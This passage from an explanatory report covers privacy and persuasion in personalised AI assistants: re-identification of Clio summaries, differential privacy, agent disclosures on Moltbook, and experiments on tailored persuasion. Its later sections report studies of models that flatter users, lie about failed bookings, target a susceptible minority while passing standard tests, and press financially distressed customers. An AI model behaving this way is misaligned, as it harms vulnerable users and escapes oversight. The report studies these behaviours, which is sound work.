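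An attacker who saw no summaries guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. With the summaries, the best version of the attack succeeded 39% of the time when Claude models ran the copy and 81% when Qwen models did. An attacker who answered only when a summary gave a clear match was almost always right.

Those figures come from samples of 1,000 chats. In larger samples, the planted conversations rarely ended up in the same cluster as the target. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack confidently revealed the disease of 26% of targets at 1,000 chats, 8% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. Most of the tests left out Clio's final privacy check, which Annamalai and colleagues examined separately and found unreliable.

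Anthropic considers such an attack possible but not worth the effort, because an outsider doesn't know in advance which period a study will sample or what it will ask. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details beforehand. Anthropic also had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish. The team identified nobody, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The risk to a typical user looks small, but Clio's protection depends on an attack being laborious. It has no mathematical guarantee that would hold however hard the attacker tried.

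### Predicting a new user from other people

Providers can also use other people's data to make a better guess about someone they hardly know. Suppose an assistant sends Nadia reminders and has to estimate how often she acts on them. It has sent three, and she acted on all of them. Three cases are too few to conclude that she always will, so a statistician would combine her average with that of similar users, a method known as partial pooling:

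estimate = w × (this user's average) + (1 − w) × (similar users' average), where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of observations of Nadia, and k is the number at which her own average counts as much as the group's. In the simplest statistical model, k is the variance in one person's behaviour from occasion to occasion divided by the variance between people. If similar users differ little from one another, k is large, and it takes more observations of Nadia for her own average to outweigh the group's.

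Suppose k is 9 and similar users act on 40% of their reminders. If Nadia has acted on all three of her reminders so far, w = 3/12 = 0.25, so other people's behaviour gets three quarters of the weight. The estimate is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 40% = 55%. If she has acted on 27 of 36 reminders by the spring, w = 36/45 = 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%.

These numbers are illustrative, but the method is standard. It lets a provider make estimates about a person who has told an assistant almost nothing. With no observations of that person, w is zero and the whole estimate comes from other people's data. If Nadia deleted her history, the provider would still have the group's average and could apply it to her as soon as she mentioned night shifts again.

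### Experiments on users

Records of ordinary use show which things tend to occur together. To find out what causes what, a provider can run an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users different versions of the assistant and comparing the results. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it had A/B tested an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of users before releasing it. Comparing use before and after a model launch can serve as a rougher experiment. METR sampled conversations with Claude's coding tool from both before and after a release to make this kind of comparison.

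Large services can detect effects too small for almost anyone else to detect. If about half of users act on a suggestion, the difference in that share between two groups of n people each has a standard error of √(0.5/n). A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguished from chance. With 500 people in each group, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the difference would have to be about 6 points. With a million in each group, the standard error is 0.07 points, so a difference of 0.15 points would be detectable.

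In a study published in 2014, Facebook researcher Adam Kramer and two colleagues altered the mix of emotional posts in the feeds of about 689,000 users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words. The effect was tiny, but pooling results from so many users revealed it. A study of a few hundred people would have been too small to detect it.

A provider could also divide the results by occupation, mood or length of use and learn, for example, which wording works best on tired people who work nights. No public evidence shows that the provider of a large assistant has run this particular experiment. It would require only random assignment and records that the personalised services already keep.

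### Combining data without collecting it

Engineers have developed ways to learn from many people while seeing less of each one. In federated learning, the provider sends a copy of a model to users' devices. Each device trains its copy on local data and returns the changed weights, and the provider averages them:

θ_new = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) θᵢ

Here θᵢ stands for the weights from device i, nᵢ for the number of examples on it and N for the total across all devices. The examples stay on the devices. Google has used this method to improve word suggestions on its Android keyboard. It would protect Nadia's privacy less with today's large assistants, because they already send her messages to the provider's servers to answer them.

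The returned weights can also reveal something about the data behind them. Secure aggregation hides the individual weights so that the server can recover only their total. Suppose Nadia's device has to report 4 and another user's device has to report 7. The two devices agree on a secret random number, 10, which Nadia's adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The server receives 14 and −3, which add up to the correct total, 11. In a real system, each device shares such numbers with many others, and a recovery procedure handles phones that lose their connection.

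A correct total can still expose someone. If the server already knows everyone's number except Nadia's, it can subtract them and find hers. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with this by adding carefully measured randomness to the result. In its common form, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

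Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The formula compares a world in which Nadia's data is in the analysis with one in which it isn't. When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely in one world as in the other. Someone who sees the result can therefore tell very little about whether she took part or what her data contained. A larger ε gives weaker protection, and a δ above zero allows a usually tiny departure from the limit.

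Suppose a provider tests reminders on 100,000 night-shift workers and 62,000 act on them. Nadia can change that count by at most one. To achieve an ε of 0.1, the provider can add random noise, typically of about 10, and publish, say, 62,007. The noise hides Nadia's contribution but barely changes the finding that 62% of night-shift workers act on reminders.

The provider can then use that finding on Nadia, even if she refused to take part, as long as it knows that she works nights. Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about one person's participation, but it still lets the provider learn how people like her respond. It allows this by design, since a medical study that revealed nothing about patients in general would be useless. A provider could therefore keep every promise about individual privacy and still become very good at influencing its users.

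The guarantee also weakens with use. Fifty results about the same people, each with an ε of 0.1, can have a combined ε of 5, which allows a ratio of about 148. Bystanders get less protection too. If five users have described Nadia's sister, removing her from the data means changing five records, so the limit for her is five times the ε that applies to a single user.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that Clio doesn't use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to rich written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues point to a newer system, Urania, that offers formal privacy guarantees. Even those guarantees would not address the kind of learning in the reminder example. Anthropic deliberately excludes conclusions about anonymous groups from its list of privacy harms, unless a group is so small that membership exposes its members. That standard is reasonable for publishing research, but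 it doesn't settle what the company that holds the findings may do with them.

### When personal agents talk to one another

Agents that know about their owners can also share that knowledge with each other, without a central analysis. Nadia's agent might reveal her shifts to a clinic's agent while arranging an appointment. In early 2026, Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, provided a large but messy test of what agents disclose. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an agent work with its owner's files, applications and past conversations.

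*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts. The agents resembled their own owners in topics, tone and style more than they resembled randomly chosen users. The researchers also used a language model to search 44,588 posts from the site's first week for personal facts about the owners, excluding any already in the agent's public description. They found at least one such fact in the posts of 34.6% of the agents.

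Most of these disclosures were mild. About 27% of agents revealed something about the owner's work, 12% a location, 4% financial information and 1% something about health. A few posts were much worse. One described an owner's severe illness and withdrawal from medication, and another described courts seizing an owner's bank accounts.

Two of the authors checked a sample of the flagged posts by hand and found that 12% were false alarms, which would be about 750 of the 6,220 posts in the count. But the count leaves out posts the model was less certain about, and judging by the same check, roughly 2,000 of those contained real disclosures. The total is therefore unlikely to be badly exaggerated.

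It is harder to say whether the owners had agreed to these disclosures. Luo and colleagues note that 47% of the disclosing posts were negative or mocking about the owner, which few people would request, but they couldn't see the private files in which owners instruct their agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) stresses that these files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an owner may have asked for a confessional or sarcastic character. Some posts may not have come from agents. The security company Wiz's report *Hacking Moltbook* found that people could post as agents with a simple web request, and that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 owners.

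Other agents' posts may also prompt agents to disclose information. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes a thread that opened with a neutral message asking for nothing sensitive. Early replies mentioned names, ages, employers and health, and later agents added family details that nobody had requested. *Form Without Function* (2026) searched Moltbook for email addresses, phone numbers and login credentials, and found apparent passwords and keys to cloud services, though it was often unclear whether they were real.

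Moltbook's best-known privacy failure came instead from the site's operators, who had stored its data in one place without proper access controls. Anyone who found a key in the public code of its web pages could read and change the database. Wiz found 1.5 million access tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The agents hadn't posted this material, and an ordinary forum for humans could have failed in the same way. But in some of the private conversations, agents had shared working credentials for other services, which made the site's mistake more damaging.

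The operators closed the gaps within hours. Meta confirmed in March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook* quotes the site's new terms, which make owners solely responsible for what their agents do there. An owner whose agent reveals a diagnosis would therefore have little claim against the site, even if the owner never told the agent to mention it.

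## Does knowing a person make an AI more persuasive?

Suppose Nadia's assistant convinces her that her city should charge drivers for entering the centre. Her record may not have contributed, since the same arguments might have convinced anyone. To find out what the record added, a researcher would have to give two groups the same AI and the same subject, and let the AI see personal information about only one group. Many studies instead compare a personalised AI with a human persuader or with no persuasion. Those comparisons measure how persuasive the AI is, but not how much of the effect comes from knowing the person.

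### How persuasive AI is in general

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at influencing people in experiments. They classed influence and manipulation as a malicious use of AI, alongside scams and cyberattacks. Evidence published later in 2026 suggests that AI can be more effective than humans, at least in conversations.

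*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

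Compared with the control group, the AI moved people about 14 points towards its position. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people about 8 points, although they had three weeks' notice, paid research time and cash bonuses. Professional canvassers moved people about 7 points. None of the 318 human persuaders had an estimated individual effect larger than the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI was limited to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it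 less well. Participants were poor at noticing false claims.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. All the participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, and the political conversations were long, typically 14 minutes.

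In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied manipulation separately from persuasion in general. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, and in one condition also told it to use manipulative tactics. The model could change what people believed and did, but using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful. Results also differed between topics and countries, so findings from British voters, for example, may not apply to Indian investors.

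Neither set of experiments compared an AI that had personal data with the same AI without it. They show that a model can be very persuasive in a conversation, but not whether having Nadia's record would make it more persuasive.

### Two studies that found gains

In four studies with 1,788 people, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages tailored to a psychological profile, such as a personality trait or political outlook. The model needed only a short prompt naming the trait. The tailored messages influenced people more than untailored ones. But the studies mostly measured how people rated the messages and what they said they would do, and someone can find a message appealing without changing their mind.

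Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested tailored persuasion in live online debates. Each of the 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. Some of the human and AI opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a person without it.

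An 81% rise in odds is much smaller than an 81% rise in probability. If p is the probability of an event, its odds are p/(1 − p). From an even baseline, p is 0.5 and the odds are 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812, and converting back gives

p = 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

So the probability rises from 50% to about 64%. From a baseline of 20%, the same rise in odds would take it to about 31%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 161% for the rise in odds. From a baseline of 50%, that range corresponds to a probability between about 56% and 72%.

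Later papers have described this result imprecisely. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison group correctly in its introduction, but later calls the figure an 81.2% increase in the *probability* of persuasion. From a 50% baseline, that would mean a 91% probability. The paper's own calculation treats the figure as an increase in odds, so the error doesn't affect it. The paper also calls 64.4% GPT-4's "success rate", which could suggest that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of people. Salvi and colleagues meant that GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive in 64.4% of comparisons between AI and human debaters, excluding ties.

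The 81% also combines two differences, because the opponent in the better-performing group was an AI and also had a profile. GPT-4 without a profile did somewhat better than humans, but the margin could have been chance. This suggests that the profile helped, but doesn't show that it accounted for all or most of the 81%.

An experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues gives reason for caution. In it, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues on which Salvi and colleagues had seen opinions change readily. GPT-4 wrote its texts from each reader's profile, but they shifted opinions no more than a neutral text that made no case. Every AI-written text was personalised, so the experiment can't isolate the profile's effect, and reading is different from debating.

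### Two larger studies that found little

In an experiment with 8,587 people, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages either with or without demographic and political details about the reader. Messages that used the details moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, and messages without them moved it by 6.20, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Giving the model more details, or different ones, made no clear difference either.

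The largest test is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomised whether the AI used personal information, and tried three ways of using it.

The simplest method was to add the person's starting opinion, and their written reasons for it, to the model's prompt. Another was to train models on earlier conversations labelled with this information and nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. The last was to train a second model to choose, from a dozen or more possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that person.

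Conversations that used personal information moved people an average of 0.43 points further on the 100-point scale than conversations that used none (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the studies. An average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation added about a twentieth of that.

Other changes mattered more than personal information. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so the gain from personal information was roughly equal to that from one or two more claims. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently in later stages, differed by 3.5 points. These gains came with lower accuracy. When the more persuasive version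 of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

In its basic form, the reply-choosing model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tended to change people's minds. A system like this would choose what to say to Nadia based on what had worked on other people. With openly available models, choosing replies this way added 2.32 points, about five times as much as personal information did. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much. Knowledge drawn from many people can therefore help a persuader more than knowledge of the person in the conversation, though the advantage was clear only in the weaker, openly available models.

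### Newer tests with donations, hobbies and heart rates

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested tailored appeals for cancer charities in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, sex, political leaning and religiosity. Each participant saw six short posts, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's group, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it.

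In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to only about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused the AI's posts but had new human-written ones, by people writing for readers like themselves. That might explain why tailoring helped only in the second experiment, but Caffier and colleagues found no clear sign that it worked better for human writers than for the AI. People did not rate the AI's tailored posts as more persuasive than its generic ones in either experiment.

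Posts tailored to the wrong person reduced donations in the first experiment, and in both experiments people found the AI's mismatched posts less persuasive than its generic ones. An assistant that relies on an out-of-date or misattributed memory could likewise be less persuasive than one with no memory.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tried to imitate how everyday assistants use what they know about their users. Their 407 British participants read about flood defences in an invented city, along with experts' advice to set aside a budget for the risks. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It gave everyone the same arguments, but for some participants it explained them with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis in the warm version.

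The neutral chatbot that made no personal references reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personal references or warmth alone reduced this effect by about 7 points out of 100, but a chatbot with both was about as persuasive as the original. People's decisions hardly differed between versions. Across versions, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot.

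The study doesn't show that personal references generally backfire. The chatbot said it was explaining things "based on your background", which is clumsier than a good assistant would be and may have made people suspicious. The analogies also made its answers longer without adding anything about floods. When Yazan and colleagues controlled for the answers' length and readability, the separate effects of personal references and warmth were no longer statistically significant.

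An AI can also use information that the person doesn't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked in virtual reality with a chatbot that argued against opinions they held. In half the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size from the headset. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without them.

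Overall, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). The odds of movement were about 3.2 times as high with the measurements, but the share of conversations with movement was only about twice as high.

This is a large effect for such a small experiment, and the experiment needs repeating. When the chatbot received the body measurements, it was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In the other conversations it had neither the measurements nor the instructions, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, and a more assertive style may have been enough to change people's ratings. The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly.

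Once participants knew about the measurements, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. But participants always learned about them halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot might also explain the change.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from missing comparison groups. Yazan and colleagues describe political experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in a retrospective analysis. When the researchers ran a further experiment that included a group given unpersonalised answers, they found no significant difference between personalised and unpersonalised answers. In work by Thomas Costello and colleagues on talking people out of conspiracy theories, every persuasive conversation was personalised, so there is no way to tell how well unpersonalised ones would have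 worked.

Comparing AI with human writers causes similar confusion. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people chose between an AI's adverts and human experts' adverts, both tailored to personality traits, and the choices split almost evenly. In a second study, the adverts used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, and 800 people preferred the AI's version 59% of the time. The AI could match experts at tailoring, but this doesn't show whether tailored adverts work better than untailored ones.

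Tailoring may also add little to generic arguments because they already cover so much. A model that knows nothing about Nadia can make two dozen points in favour of the driving charge. If she cares about air quality because her mother has asthma, one of those points will probably be about air quality. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in their 2026 study that the number of claims may matter partly because a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a given person finds convincing. Knowing which argument to choose would help more when there is room for only one. That could help explain why Matz and colleagues found gains from tailoring short messages, although Hackenburg and Margetts also used short messages and found no gain.

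Even an unpersonalised AI soon picks up information about the user in a conversation. If Nadia replies that the charge would be unfair to people who work nights, she reveals something important about herself, and the model can answer that objection. The conversations in the 2025 *Levers* experiments averaged seven turns. The 0.43 points therefore measure what personal information adds to what people reveal as they talk, and understate the full value of knowing them.

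The profiles also contained little detail. Age, sex and party are weak clues to which argument will persuade someone, and a person may not care much about these categories. Yazan and colleagues cite Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz's argument that tailoring shouldn't help in that case, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, tailoring helped on issues where people held weak or moderate views, but not on those they felt strongly about.

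The political experiment with 76,977 people deserves the most weight because it varied personal information at random and was large enough to measure a small effect precisely. The best estimate is that having a basic profile of the person adds less than one point to the persuasive effect of an AI arguing a political case in conversation. Salvi and colleagues' result is compatible with a larger gain in short, structured debates, but the comparison in their headline figure can't show how large it is.

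### What the experiments left out

Most of these experiments gave the AI a participant's answers to a questionnaire. Nadia's assistant has months of her private conversations, including what she has said about her tablets, her money worries and her guilt about her mother. It would also have a record of which suggestions she had followed and how it had worded each one. It could raise a subject late at night after a quarrel, when she was least inclined to argue, or build its case around her guilt. Most of the experiments tested none of this. The researchers chose the time and the subject, which was often a policy that mattered little to the participants.

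The AI in these experiments was also a stranger to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we know can be unusually effective, and that an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already trusts. An assistant that has helped Nadia every day for a year might earn some of that trust. It would also mostly be helping and agreeing with her, whereas the AI in these experiments was usually trying to change someone's mind.

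A long private record would not necessarily make an assistant much more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from adding more details to a profile, and the three methods in the *Levers* experiments, which used between two and eleven pieces of information, gave similarly small gains. If this pattern continued, even a very full record would add little. But all of those profiles contained much the same kind of information, and the effect of going from two survey answers to eleven may be a poor guide to the effect of a thousand conversations. Without evidence about such records, we can't tell whether they would add a little influence or a lot.

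Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more realistic test by posting AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its members. They tailored some of the comments to traits that a model had inferred from people's earlier posts. The forum's moderators and many outside researchers objected that nobody had consented to being studied or manipulated. The team decided not to publish the work, so it hasn't been peer reviewed and its figures shouldn't count as evidence here.

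Better evidence is hard to get because a realistic test would have to give an AI people's private histories and let it try to influence them on something that matters. People who know they are in such a test may also be more on their guard. Researchers could ask volunteers for consent in advance, keep to harmless subjects such as exercise or saving, and randomly choose the days on which the assistant may use its memory. They could then compare each volunteer's days with and without memory, recording what the volunteers did as well as what they said.

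## Why might a personalised model flatter or exploit its user?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose what the AI should argue for. A model can also influence people in ways nobody chose if its developers train it to give answers that users like. The mildest result is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### Training on user approval

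Suppose Nadia tells her assistant that she has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets because they made her dizzy, and asks whether that was sensible. The assistant could urge her to ring her doctor today or praise her for listening to her body. She is tired and the praise is nicer to read, so she gives that answer a thumbs-up.

The provider collects many such ratings and adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the well-rated ones become more probable and answers like the badly rated ones less probable. Then it releases the new version and collects ratings again. This process can teach the model to give bad medical advice without anyone intending it, because the training uses only the rating, which records how Nadia felt when she read the answer and not what happened to her blood pressure.

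Information about users changes what this training produces. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to flattery, and people give a thumbs-up at these invented rates:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users (2%) | 40% | 90% |
| Everyone else (98%) | 70% | 20% |

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to flattery, and approve of 40% of frank answers but 90% of flattering ones. The other 98% approve of 70% of frank answers. A model that can't tell users apart gets the most approval by being frank with everyone (0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 40% = 69.4%). A model that can tell them apart gets more by flattering only the susceptible users (0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4%). The gain is only one percentage point, but training on approval still pushes the model towards flattering them.

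The evidence that people reward agreement is more mixed than this example suggests. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people spent a few minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration with an AI that took a side. They found it more trustworthy, competent and warm when it shared their opinion. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between AI answers and found only a weak preference for agreement. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections. In many of these cases the user was right, so agreeing was the correct response.

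There were exceptions when users had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers, voters preferred the more agreeable answer to such claims by 23.4 points. In the collection with the weakest overall preference, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Human approval therefore does not always teach models to flatter, but some groups of raters do reward flattery on some subjects. This matters in practice because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in preparing the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for being too flattering.

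Developers can introduce the same pressure without user ratings, because many now have a second model grade answers against written criteria. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write criteria for "supportiveness", without mentioning sycophancy, it wrote criteria that rewarded validating users' views. They then trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values, one value at a time. On average, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to increase sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant criteria can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens.

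### A model that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration of targeting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, and the researchers repeated the cycle of rating and training several times.

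In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and approved of answers that supported this. The model learned to encourage them. In another, the model's booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and didn't like hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

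At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Each user had a short background, and the minority's backgrounds suggested that they were dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible.

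An average-user test can easily miss this. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model misbehaves with 90% of them and nobody else, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 1.8%

If a model misbehaves with 1.8% of its users, a test on 50 randomly chosen users has about a 40% chance of finding no misbehaviour. Among 1.2 billion users, 1.8% is almost 22 million people. A test without user records might find nothing, however many questions it used, because the clues that trigger the behaviour would be missing. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

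Adding ordinary safety training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to spot.

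The experiments involved no real people, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what such ratings can train a model to do, but not how many people would give them. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough to cause the problem. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. An assistant's own users give it much more information about themselves. Training separate weights for each user would probably make the problem worse, because each person's ratings could then directly shape their own model.

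### Exploiting a weakness without being told to

No provider is publicly known to have trained an assistant that learned from real ratings to target susceptible users. Later research shows that current models will use a person's weakness when given a reason to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 invented situations. In one, an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund every time. When the company had secretly instructed it to get customers to take the voucher, it recommended the voucher *because* money was tight.

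The basic instruction named only the sale the company wanted and didn't mention the customer's weaknesses. To measure whether models targeted these weaknesses, the researchers compared each message with a version that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". Among the nine open models, the company's goal raised the share of replies that used the customer's situation as pressure by 10.4 percentage points more when the customer was short of money than when she wasn't. For anxiety, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who had nobody to talk to fared no worse than those who did, and the models exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than those who had it.

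Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's option, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the option in about 2% of replies or fewer. The customers were only written messages, so the experiment can't show how many people would have taken the voucher. The models were following an instruction here, not learning from approval, but the instruction didn't tell them to use the hardship. An assistant with a memory wouldn't need Nadia to mention her money worries in that conversation, because it could already have them on record.

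### What memory does to agreement

Stored information can also make a model more agreeable without further training. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. In each case, other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations in the input, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

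| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

Knowing the user can't explain all of this, because conversations that had nothing to do with any student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may matter more than the context itself. They built the profiles themselves because the memory features of commercial assistants weren't available for this kind of test.

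Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of a relevant profile from that of extra text. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited agreement, each tailored to an invented person, and gave them to 14 models. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. A long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered inappropriate agreement. When that conversation came between the matching profile and the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

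The right profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it, so people who resist correction may receive less of it. The study used invented people and deliberately difficult messages, so we can't infer from these rates how often this happens in ordinary use.

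Memory systems cause part of the problem by what they leave out. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief and the assistant could push back. They later asked a model a question on the same subject. With the whole earlier conversation available, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken view on 5.7% of the moral questions it had first answered correctly. It switched on 41.2% when it had only notes made by Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

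The notes tended to record the user's belief without the assistant's objection. If Nadia said that her sister had no right to a say in their mother's care, and the assistant disagreed, the note might record only Nadia's opinion. Months later, the assistant would read that opinion without its own reply. When a user in the experiment had admitted the mistake during the original conversation, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

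### Too much personalisation

A model can also overuse what it knows about its user without agreeing to anything false. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. About half of the questions tested whether the model kept giving similar answers to different questions. A quarter tested whether it brought in personal details where they didn't belong, such as a love of cooking in an answer about web protocols. The rest tested for sycophancy.

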